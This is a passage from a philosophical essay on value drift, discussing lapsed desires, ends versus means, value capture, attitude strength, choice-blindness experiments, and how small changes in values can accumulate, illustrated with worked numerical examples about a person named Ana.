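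The problem is most serious for the Self-interest Theory, if it counts desires from a person's whole life. The man who worked for Venice might develop a new passion in old age and stop caring what happens to the city. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of caring about Venice may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. He should then keep paying into the fund, though he doesn't want to and never will again. A defender of the theory could say that past desires don't count because they are past. But Parfit thinks it would then be harder to explain why future desires, which aren't present either, should count as much as present ones.

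### Whether fulfilling a past desire benefits the person

Some philosophers accept that it does a person good to fulfil a desire she no longer has. A desire is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the desire still exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later on, even if by then she is too selfish to want to. We also carry out the wishes of the dead. Their case seems similar even though they never changed their minds, because Parfit also stopped wanting to be a poet without coming to think less of poetry.

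Those who think people benefit when a lapsed desire is fulfilled disagree about when the benefit occurs. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, though he doesn't dislike the idea, and at thirty his employer posts him there for two years. On H. E. Baber's view, Gary benefits at thirty, when he is in Japan, while on Dale Dorsey's he benefits at twenty-one, when he had the desire. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, also argues that fulfilling a lapsed desire is good for the person.

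Choo thinks that Gary doesn't benefit. At thirty he is getting something he doesn't care about, and at twenty-one he was still years away from getting what he wanted. This seems right, but most of us would assume that young Gary wanted to live in Japan only if he still liked the idea. In that case his desire was conditional, and every theory implies that he gains nothing. The case counts against Baber and Dorsey only if he wanted to live there even if he lost interest, which is an unusual thing to want.

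In *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, Sarch (2013) discusses a dying atheist who comes to want a visit from a priest. If his earlier desires still count, keeping the priest away might be better for him. Bykvist objects that we should respect a person's autonomy at each stage of life. Chris Heathwood complains that counting long-gone desires can be as paternalistic as deciding what is good for people from a list. Sarch replies that anyone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants should accept such results. He suggests that we resist them partly because we experience our present selves more vividly than we remember our earlier ones, and so care more about what is good for us now. This explanation would not show that favouring the present self makes the whole life go best.

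Sarch may be right about where the intuition comes from, but giving past desires full weight has other consequences that are hard to explain away in the same way. In one of Rønnow-Rasmussen's cases, a man is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents. He doesn't mind either way. His sister used to be strongly against selling and is now mildly in favour. If only the strength of the preferences matters, he should keep the house, frustrating what his sister wants now for the sake of a wish she has given up. Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between a world of living beings who have the experiences they want and an empty world that contains everything the dead had wanted. On this view, the empty world would be better if there were enough dead people with strong enough preferences. Discounting past preferences would not remove this problem, because a larger number of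 dead people could make up for the discount.

The man who worked for Venice has a better claim than the boy who wanted to be a poet. If the city is destroyed, his fifty years of work will have been in vain, and Parfit thinks one could defensibly say, or deny, that this would make his life go worse. But that gives weight to what the man did as well as what he wanted. A man who had wished for fifty years that somebody would save Venice, but had done nothing to help, would have much less at stake.

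### When the lapse itself is a loss

Losing a desire can be a loss for a person even when the lapsed desire no longer gives her any reason to act. Depression might take away a man's appetite for food, music and company. If he wanted these things only while he enjoyed them, his desires are cancelled rather than frustrated, and his old love of concerts gives him no reason to sit through one now. Yet he has lost a great deal, because he used to enjoy his life and no longer does.

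When a desire for enjoyment lapses "without loss", this means only that the person doesn't miss out on anything the desire was for. She may still be worse off without the desire. One test is whether she would rather have the desire satisfied or cancelled. People don't always prefer to have a conditional desire satisfied, though a comment on *Desires with Presuppositions* suggests that they do. A walker who wants water whenever she is thirsty may be just as happy not to get thirsty. But Ana would probably rather go on playing and enjoying football than lose interest in it. So a future in which she has lost interest can be worse by her earlier values, even though it doesn't frustrate her desire to play.

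An unconditional desire can also fade without loss. Parfit notes that far more things are worth caring about than anyone can care about in one life, so our concern can move from one to another without our thinking any less of the first. The passenger who forgets the stranger from the train has not become a worse person or made his life go worse. If he met her again and could easily help her, he would have a reason to do so because she needed help, not because he had once wanted her to succeed. Likewise, if Ana stopped caring about her sister, her sister's needs would still give Ana reasons to help, and it would be a loss if Ana no longer noticed them.

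## Values held as ends and values held as means

Ana saves because money would let her help someone. Saving is one of her instrumental values, or means, whereas her sister's welfare is a final value, or end. If she lost interest in saving, then to judge whether the change was a loss, we would want to know what happened to the people she was saving for. A change in means can be a loss, because people sometimes drop a means they still need, and sometimes a means turns into an end.

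### Final value and intrinsic value

People often contrast instrumental value with "intrinsic" value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists value "in itself" and value "for its own sake" among the usual definitions of intrinsic value, as if they were the same. Christine Korsgaard (1983) argues in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* that they are different. She contrasts means with ends according to whether someone values a thing for the sake of something else or for its own sake. Extrinsic and intrinsic value differ instead in whether the thing's value comes from another source or from the thing itself.

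Something can therefore be an end for a person and still have only extrinsic value. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, people want happiness for its own sake, but it is good only in someone with a good will. In *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), an online discussion of her article, Eric Brown reads the Stoics as holding a similar view of health, that it is valuable as an end but not intrinsically.

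Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts most of this but thinks Korsgaard's categories leave something out. Her example is Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so it is neither an end nor a means to him. Langton also points out that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do. So how people value a thing may differ from the value it has. For example, a miser loves money for its own sake though it has only instrumental value, and a schemer treats people as mere means though they have intrinsic value.

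A miser who stops loving money for itself has lost a final value, but his life has lost nothing of intrinsic value. It is much worse if a man who once loved a friend now keeps up the friendship only for the friend's contacts. He still values his friend, and they may meet as often as before, but he now values the friend as a means and no longer as an end.

### The substitution test

We can test whether someone values a thing only as a means by asking whether she would drop it if she could achieve the same end another way. Ana would stop saving if an insurance policy offered the same help for less money. But she would accept no substitute for her sister's welfare, because she doesn't want it for the sake of anything else.

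*The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, by Miles Tucker, quotes a harder case from Korsgaard. People who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas were warmer. Korsgaard concludes that a person can value a mink coat as she might value travel or peace of mind, even though nobody would care about coats if human beings didn't feel the cold. But a parka replaces only the coat's warmth. Someone who wants a mink coat in order to look rich might happily take a diamond necklace instead. When a person refuses a substitute, we learn only that she doesn't want the original merely for the end the substitute serves.

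Tucker denies that the coat has final value. He argues that if a thing has final value, its value can't depend on the value of something else, whereas the coat's value depends partly on the value of keeping warm. He thinks the same of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and suggests that such things have sentimental value instead. Even if he is right about what the pen is worth, a collector might still treasure it for its own sake.

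The substitution test is not enough on its own, as Rudolph's ring shows. He would refuse to swap it for an identical ring, so it passes the test. But if he decided that his marriage had been a sham, he might put the ring in a drawer and forget about it. So we should also ask whether the person would still want the thing if what she connects it with were gone.

Parfit's question, whether a desire is conditional on its own persistence, is different from both of these. Ana wants to play football only while she enjoys it, even though football is an end for her. Saving is a means, but she wants her future self to save even if she has lost interest in it by then, because her sister might still need the money.

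### Ends and means in terms of expected utility

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to state the distinction precisely. He first suggests that people want instrumental values only for their expected consequences, and terminal values (his term for final values) regardless of further consequences. But he wouldn't save his sister's life if that would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, even though her life isn't merely a means. He therefore turns to a formula like Jeffrey's, in which an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

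Suppose a woman with pneumonia has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. If her brother gives her survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utilities depend only on whether she lives or dies, so penicillin matters to him only through its effect on the probabilities, as fluoride did in the toothpaste example.

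This also helps answer the claim that everyone's only end is their own happiness. If that were true, Ana's concern for her sister would be a means to her own peace of mind, and losing the concern would be harmless if she found peace of mind elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that a mother helps her son only because she enjoys believing that he is well. When someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky answers that this confuses the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome. Everyone who chooses an action ranks it above the alternatives, whatever outcome they are trying to bring about.

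In the simplest version of the formula, actions lead straight to outcomes, so there are no instrumental values. They appear when a planner thinks about chains of causes. If money usually makes it possible to help, aiming for money is easier than working out every possible use for it. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a shortcut in calculation, which a planner should abandon when it stops working. For example, someone who needs to get into her car to drive to the shops doesn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would get her in.

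People sometimes go on caring about a means that has stopped working, or lose interest in one that still works, which an ideal planner would never do. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain doesn't clearly separate ends from means, since "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief. He thinks we can often find out where a value came from by asking whether we would still do X if Y were true, but he warns that such questions can mislead us.

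### What it costs to drop a means

On the simple view, a change in how much a person values a means is no loss as long as the person's ends stay the same. Suppose Ana saves the rent from a lodger. Her savings have a 0.5 chance of securing help for her sister that Ana values at 10, and otherwise they achieve nothing, so saving is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Then her sister wins a scholarship, and the chance that the money will help falls to 0.1. Saving is now worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and Ana loses nothing if she values it proportionally less.

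Now suppose there is no scholarship and the chance stays at 0.5, but Ana gets bored with saving and stops caring about it. Her loss is 5 minus the value of her next best means. She loses 1 if she gives her sister the lodger's room instead, which is worth 4, and 5 if she does nothing.

| What happens | What saving is worth | What Ana does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister wins a scholarship | 1 | Cares less about saving, to match | 0 |
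| Ana gets bored with saving | 5 | Gives her sister the room, worth 4 | 1 |
| Ana gets bored with saving | 5 | Nothing | 5 |
| Ana wrongly believes that her sister has won a scholarship | 5 | Nothing | 5 |

What Ana values hasn't changed in the last case, but her mistake causes as large a loss as her boredom would. These figures, like the loss L by a person's earlier values, measure each plan by what Ana wanted at the start. The later Ana could reject L because her ends had changed, but here she still wants to help her sister, so if she looked at the figures, she would have to agree that she had lost something.

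So the simple view holds only if the means has become less useful or the person has something equally good to replace it. Some means are particularly hard to replace because they serve many ends. A young man who stops looking after his health may not need it for anything he wants to do this year, but at fifty he may need it for things he hasn't yet thought of wanting.

### Mixed values and the choice of a cause

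People value many things both as ends and as means. Ana enjoys football, and it also keeps her fit. Say a match is worth 3 to her for the enjoyment and 2 for the exercise. If she could get the same exercise by swimming, she would still want to play football. If she lost interest in football and swam instead, she would lose the 3 but keep the 2.

The two kinds of value may also depend on each other. In *Educational Values*, the American philosopher John Dewey argues that pupils should at some point appreciate every subject for its own sake, arithmetic as much as poetry. He thinks a pupil who never does will be worse at using the subject for other purposes. If so, an engineer who stops enjoying mathematics may also become worse at her job.

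A value can also specify an end. For example, a person who chooses famine relief as her cause specifies what she means by doing good. Feeding hungry people is itself a way of doing good, while saving money is a means because it pays for help given later. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post on Korsgaard's article, separates whether we value something as an end from whether it is of ultimate concern or contributes value to something larger. Someone could care about famine relief for its own sake and still see it as one part of doing good.

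Suppose Ana moves her donations from famine relief to malaria prevention because she learns that this will save more lives. If she cared about famine relief only as a way of helping strangers, she has lost nothing. Any of Jurczyk's interviewees who switched causes for this reason also lost nothing by the values they started with. But someone who has worked for a famine charity for ten years may also care about the particular region and its people. They would hesitate to leave for an equally good cause, and if they stopped caring about the region, they would lose something that malaria prevention doesn't replace.

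### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but he accepts that people want other things for their own sakes. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it so closely with the things they want that they come to want money itself. Their desire to have it can grow even as their desire for those things fades. Mill thinks much the same happens with power, fame and virtue. He thinks people first wanted virtue only because it led to pleasure and protected them from pain.

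Mill says that money or virtue then becomes a part of the person's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore accuses him of contradicting himself. Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, yet he admits that they desire money too. But we can accept what Mill says about how people come to love money without accepting his theory of happiness. A miser who won't spend his money on anything no longer treats it as a means, whether or not we call it part of his happiness.

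Mill generally approves of this tendency. He thinks life would have few sources of happiness if people could not come to enjoy things they first wanted only as means. He accepts the love of money, power and fame only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness, but he wants people to love virtue as strongly as possible.

Ana might likewise come to enjoy watching her savings grow. At first this is a gain, since she has a new pleasure and is less likely to give up saving when it gets dull. But if her sister then needs help and Ana can't bear to part with the money, the new end keeps her from achieving the one she was saving for.

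Honesty is different. If someone at first tells the truth only to avoid punishment, and later comes to care about honesty for its own sake, other people can trust her even when she could lie and get away with it. Mill wanted virtue to become a habit that no longer depends on pleasure and pain because such a habit makes people reliable in this way. If she later went back to being honest only when it benefited her, other people might not notice for years, but they would have lost their grounds for trusting her.

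### Allport on motives that outlive their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argues that adult motives in general develop in this way. He uses "functional autonomy" to mean that a motive grows out of earlier motives but no longer depends on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after he has become a wealthy banker. A student who takes a course because it is compulsory may find the subject absorbing for the rest of his life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even if his high standards lose him money.

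Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept it up after they had eaten their fill. W. C. Olson put collodion, a syrupy solution, on rats' ears. A month later the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Factory workers who had sped up for special incentives stayed at the faster pace after the incentives ended. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the rats or the workers had come to value what they were doing. Allport has to rely mainly on everyday cases like the sailor's to show that. But the sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage. If so, he gained a new end alongside his wages, and no means turned into an end.

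William McDougall objected that if means could become motives, our most practised skills should be our strongest motives, yet people don't usually walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill is a motive in itself only while the person is still learning it. A child learning to walk does walk for the sake of it, and adults stay interested in art or science because they never finish learning about them. This suggests that some interests fade because the person has little left to learn. Someone who gives up crosswords once they have become easy may already have had all the enjoyment they could get from improving.

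Gains and losses vary greatly between Allport's cases. The student has gained an interest and no longer needs the requirement that led him to it. Allport also describes a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours or the law, or hopes he will support her in old age. She comes to love him, and stands by him even if he becomes a criminal and uses up everything she has. Although that outcome is a disaster judged by her original motives, the mother and child have still gained a loving relationship.

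Another of Allport's examples is a businessman who is financially secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans. If he went into business to be secure, he has lost what he wanted from it, though he may have gained work he finds absorbing. His new end is a problem because it interferes with an old one he still has reason to care about. The workman's high standards can also cost him money, but his customers benefit from them, and he may reasonably think they are worth the lost money.

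### Value capture

In Mill's and Allport's cases, people usually add an end to the ones they had. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes cases where a simplified measure replaces the value it stood for. Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. She encounters an explicit version of a value, often through an institution, that is typically simplified or expressed as a number. She then lets this version, unchanged, dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

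A relative of Nguyen's went on a long holiday in Europe with two old friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen doesn't object to every use of such a measure. A person who wants to be healthy may aim for a number of steps each day because that is easier to act on than a vague idea of health. If she checks after a few months whether she feels better, and changes the target if she doesn't, she is still using the target as a means. Someone whose values have been captured keeps pursuing step counts even when it hurts her knees. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that goal.

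Value capture can be hard to notice because people may keep describing their values as they always did. An academic might sincerely say that he cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of his papers by how often people cite it. Nguyen calls this "application capture". If we asked this academic, he would probably say he would give up citations for understanding, so the substitution test is more reliable if we look at what he does when he has to choose between them.

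Nguyen's main case study comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of *US News and World Report's* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, students often chose by visiting schools, talking to people and thinking about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most of the prospective students in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder examined seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school they could. Some were only responding to employers, who also look at the rankings, so their values may not have changed. Others may have had no settled idea of what they wanted from law school, in which case they lost the chance to form a richer value, not one they already held.

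People whose values are captured also gain motivation, a way to see how well they are doing, and an easy way to explain themselves to others. Many people buy Fitbits for these reasons. But Nguyen thinks capture has a drawback even when a person consents to it, because institutions need measures that work for everyone, and these are unlikely to fit her particular life. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them as delicately as he could, and he flourished. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people need to try out their aims and adjust them based on experience.

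This argument is more convincing for values about a person's own life than for values about other people. If Ana adjusted her giving to suit her feelings, she might end up supporting whichever charity sent her the most touching letters. Using a standard measure, such as how many deaths a charity prevents per thousand pounds, could help her do more for the strangers she wants to help. Nguyen accepts that shared, precise targets can be worth their drawbacks for things like vaccination and climate change. But Ana would still have to treat the measure as a guide to how much good she was doing. A measure would have replaced her value if she came to care only about giving away a tenth of her salary, and no longer about whether it helped anyone.

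### Dewey's objection

Dewey saw ends and means as a continuum, not as sharply separate, because whatever a person achieves as an end becomes a means to something further, and people form their ends while acting, not beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a newborn baby. At first the baby cries from hunger without any end in view. It then notices that crying brings food, and begins to cry in order to be fed. Adults' ends also lead to further ends. If Ana's sister gets well, she can finish her degree and then look for the job she wants.

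Dewey is right that the same thing can be both an end and a means, but the distinction still holds, because a person may value one thing for the sake of another and not the reverse. Ana saves for her sister's sake, but she doesn't want her sister to do well in order to give her savings a purpose. Also, some means only bring about the end and aren't part of it. If a pill would cure a patient's toothache just as well as drilling, he would gladly skip the drilling.

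Dewey's view casts doubt on the assumption that a person's ends can remain intact while she neglects the means to them. He thought the care someone takes over the means is a better measure of how much she values an end than anything she says about it. If Ana stopped saving, she might have found a better way to help. But if she also stopped giving to charity and ignored every other opportunity to help strangers, she would probably be wrong to say she cared about them as much as ever.

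## Weakly held preferences

Ana's preference for a window seat is weak by Dewey's measure, because she takes no trouble to get one. It seems she would lose very little if the preference disappeared. But people call preferences weak for several reasons, and some of these have little to do with how bad it would be to lose the preference.

### What makes a preference weak

We sometimes call a preference weak because the person feels little when she thinks about its object, but feeling is a poor guide to how much she cares. Ana may long for an ice cream on a hot afternoon and go for weeks without feeling much about her sister's welfare, though she cares far more about her sister.

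A preference may also have little effect on what a person does. A man who checks his phone a hundred times a day and writes to his grandmother twice a year may sincerely say that she matters to him far more than anything on the phone. Dewey would doubt him, and the doubt would be fair if the man never wrote to her at all. But the phone is always in his pocket, and habit may explain most of the difference in how often he does each.

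In *Well-Being* (1986), the philosopher James Griffin thought that the strength of a desire, in the sense that bears on how well someone's life goes, is where she would rank it if she were calm and properly understood what she was ranking. He didn't measure it by how intensely she feels the desire or how strongly it moves her to act. On his view, the grandmother would rank well above the phone.

A ranking gives only an order, though, and we often want to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Ana might rank her health above money and still accept a slightly higher risk of catching a cold for fifty pounds. How much she would give up can also depend on how much she already has. Someone with plenty of drinking water would pay almost nothing for another glass, but that doesn't mean water hardly matters to her.

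A preference can also look weak because the person is uncertain. Suppose Ana thinks there is a one in ten chance that fish feel pain, and sparing a fish would be worth 50 to her if they do. Ben is sure that fish feel pain but doesn't think it matters much, so sparing one is worth 5 to him. They will make the same choices about whether to eat fish, because 0.1 × 50 = 5. But if a convincing study showed that fish do feel pain, sparing one would become ten times as important to Ana and no more important to Ben. If both of them had stopped caring about fish before the study came out, Ana would have lost the more important concern.

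A weak preference can last a lifetime. Ana may have mildly preferred window seats since she was four, and may go on preferring them until she dies. Strong preferences can also be brief. A teenager may be ready to fight anyone who insults his favourite band, then have a different favourite a few months later.

Trade-off weight is the most useful of these senses for judging what a person loses when a preference fades, as long as it reflects the trade-offs she would make after thinking about them and not the ones she makes out of habit. The other senses are at best evidence of that weight.

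### Strong and weak attitudes

Psychologists have studied strength mostly in attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable opinions of something. In *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, Howe and Krosnick describe strong attitudes as those that resist change, stay stable over time, and influence what people think and do. Their 2017 review of attitude strength discusses one feature that may make an attitude strong, the importance a person attaches to it. If two voters hold the same opinion about a tax but it matters to only one of them, it may affect only that person's vote. According to Roberts (2017), in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality*, weaker attitudes tend to be less coherent, shift more easily, and depend more on how a survey asks its questions.

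On this definition, resisting change is part of what makes an attitude strong, so it follows that strong attitudes seldom change. We would need evidence to show that the attitudes people rank highest on reflection are also the most durable. If they are, we could expect most value drift to affect things the person cares little about, which would be reassuring.

The connection is probably looser than that, since Ana's liking for window seats is durable but has almost no influence on her life. Weak attitudes also aren't always easier to change. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since the mid-1990s, says that the assumption that virtually all persuasion techniques work better on weak attitudes has needed revision. The review also recommends measuring each aspect of strength both structurally and by asking people about it. Some experiments suggest that asking people is not enough.

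### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

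Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps that people picked out only afterwards, even if they also wrongly said other photographs had been swapped, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. They did better when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed at most 27 per cent of the swaps as they happened.

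Most of them then explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for real choices found these as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, so the original preference had not always vanished. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have noticed such a trick.

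A preference between photographs of two strangers is about as weak as a preference can be in almost every sense. Nothing depends on it, and the participants had no reason to remember it. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. So the results show that a preference can guide a choice and then leave so little behind that the person will defend the opposite choice a few seconds later. They don't show that people had no preference when they chose.

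Something similar happens with moral opinions, which is more surprising. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can ever be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

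Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. By this time a slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing two statements that reversed the originals. Someone who had strongly agreed that the monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants noticed 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed news issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. When they objected at the time, they usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged what participants had said in defence of each position. They found that 53 per cent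 of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

These opinions were not especially weak. The researchers left out every answer at the neutral midpoint, and the reversals that people missed moved their answers by 4.4 points on average. People noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of 1s and 9s. Hall and colleagues add that the size of the change alone might explain why people noticed these more often, since a 9 became a 1 while a 6 became only a 4. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others. Politically active participants did seem to notice more reversals on the news issues, perhaps because they had argued about those issues before.

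A person's preference may even move towards the one she believes she already holds. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention studies in which people came to like a rejected option more within seconds of being presented with it as their own choice. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of their participants might have kept their reversed opinions if nobody had told them about the trick. That would be value drift without any argument, experience or pressure, and the person would not know that anything had changed.

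### When there was nothing settled to lose

Someone who states a view and defends the opposite one a few minutes later may never have had a view. Hall and colleagues take this suggestion seriously but are reluctant to accept it, because it would imply that half of Sweden's population had no real attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. Blaming the questionnaire is also uncomfortable, because it was much like those researchers use all the time.

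There is a less drastic explanation for at least some of the reversals. A person who sees her own pen mark beside a statement has good evidence that she agreed with it. If asked why, she will look for reasons for it, and on a question like government surveillance she will find some, because privacy and safety both matter. She may have cared about both without ever deciding how to balance them. In that case, she has changed her answer without changing either value. Hall and colleagues similarly suggest that a readiness to see the other side of a complicated issue may not be a bad thing.

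The political scientist Philip Converse had raised a similar doubt about surveys in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. People's answers in 1960 matched their answers from 1956 about as well as they matched those from 1958. Converse inferred that a small group had firm views on the question, while most of the others answered more or less at random.

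We can use his reasoning to tell unsettled opinions from changing ones. Someone who answers yes or no by tossing a coin will contradict her previous answer half the time, whether we ask again after a week or after ten years. If people's values are gradually changing, more of their answers should differ the longer we wait. But Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions produce random variation even in the answers of people with settled views, so inconsistent answers don't prove that someone has no settled view.

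People have reasons to give an opinion they don't have. Howe and Krosnick describe an experiment in which people were asked about a proposed environmental clean-up plan. Some told the interviewer their answer, and others wrote it down and put it in a sealed ballot box. More people said they had no opinion when they answered privately, and the difference was greatest among those with the least formal education. In other studies, people were less likely to say they had no opinion in a second interview on the same topic, apparently because the first had started them thinking. Researchers who compare the two interviews might record a change of opinion when the person had only just formed one.

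A changed answer may not be evidence of a changed value. Suppose Ana says in a survey at thirty that the arts deserve more public money, and in another at forty that they deserve less. If she had never thought about it and both times said the first thing that came into her head, she has not lost a value. On Svavarsdóttir's account, valuing involves stable dispositions, so Ana had no value to lose. It would be different if she had spent her twenties campaigning to save her local theatre.

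But plenty of weak preferences are settled. If you asked Ana about window seats every week for a year, she would give the same answer every time. So we still need to know how much a person loses when a weak preference she really had fades.

### Why losing a weak value might cost little

Suppose that Ana cares about friendship, comfort and variety, with weights of 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02. She is choosing between two ways of life. One gives her 10 units of friendship, 6 of comfort and 5 of variety. The other gives her 10.1 of friendship and 6 of comfort, but every day is exactly like the one before, so it gives her no variety at all. If value adds up, each life is worth

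0.6 × friendship + 0.38 × comfort + 0.02 × variety

| | Friendship | Comfort | Variety | Score by the old weights | Score once variety counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied life | 10 | 6 | 5 | 8.38 | 8.28 |
| Repetitive life | 10.1 | 6 | 0 | 8.34 | 8.34 |

At first Ana prefers the varied life. Once she stops caring about variety, she picks the repetitive one for a tiny gain in friendship. By her old weights, the repetitive life is worse by 8.38 − 8.34 = 0.04, less than half of one per cent.

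The loss would be small whatever the options were, as long as variety stays between 0 and 5. After the change, Ana chooses the life with the highest combined total for friendship and comfort, so that total can't be lower than before. She can lose at most 5 units of variety, which were worth 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to her. This is the best argument for not worrying about weak values, and it seems right for a preference about window seats.

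It depends on adding, though. Suppose instead that the three values multiply, with the same weights as exponents:

friendship^0.6 × comfort^0.38 × variety^0.02

The varied life then scores about 8.1. The repetitive life scores 0, because its last factor is zero and the factors are multiplied together. Once that factor drops out of her calculation, Ana prefers the repetitive life, by about 7.91 to 7.86. By her old values, choosing it means losing the entire 8.1 for slightly better friendships.

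We should add or multiply depending on whether the other things keep their value when one is missing. An afternoon with friends is just as good even if Ana had an aisle seat on the way there, so it makes sense to add the value of the seat. It's less clear that friendship would be worth much in a life in which she had the same conversation every day. If it would be worth nothing, we should multiply.

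However, the product is an odd way to represent a weak value, as we can see by adding a little variety to the repetitive life.

| Variety in the repetitive life | Score if values add | Score if values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.36 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 8.34 | 7.2 |
| 0.000001 | 8.34 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 8.34 | 0 |

With a millionth of a unit of variety, the life is still worth about three quarters as much as the varied life. The disaster comes only when the last trace of variety disappears. It is hard to believe that anyone's values work like this, or that we could measure variety precisely enough to know whether any was left.

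More plausibly, Ana may need a certain amount of variety and not care much about having more. While she had plenty, she would give some up for little in return, as she would a glass of water, so her preference would look weak. But if she stopped caring about variety and let it fall below what she needs, she could lose a great deal well before she had none. So before we call a value weak, we should ask what the person would give up to keep the last of it, as well as what she would give up to get a little more.

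### Small changes that accumulate

Many small losses may add up to a large one. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die. But suppose the pill would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He still wouldn't kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the million dollars to charity, so he accepts.

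Gandhi might decide after careful thought that he could safely take five of these pills. But when he decides about the sixth, he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and he is slightly less bothered by the prospect of losing more. If he is always comfortable with becoming five points less reluctant than he currently is, he will keep taking pills until, after a hundred, he has no reluctance left.

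Each Gandhi measures the loss from his own starting point. Suppose they all count a drop of d points below their own level as a loss of (d/5)². Every set of five pills is then a loss of 1 by the values of the man who takes it, and the total loss over twenty sets appears to be 20. By the original Gandhi's values, the full drop of 100 points is a loss of (100/5)² = 400. So a person who checks at every step that she is losing very little can still end up with values that her earlier self would have tried very hard to avoid.

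Alexander doesn't think Gandhi should refuse the first pill, which is nearly free money. He suggests that Gandhi set up a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary limit that he commits to in advance and then defends. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or leave his most treasured possessions with a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Like the Russian's document, this binds a later self who may want to go further, but it allows some change.

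Alexander uses the same method on himself when he plays a computer game in the evening. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 another ten do too. If he decides beforehand to stop at midnight, he can tell himself that the alternative is probably playing all night.

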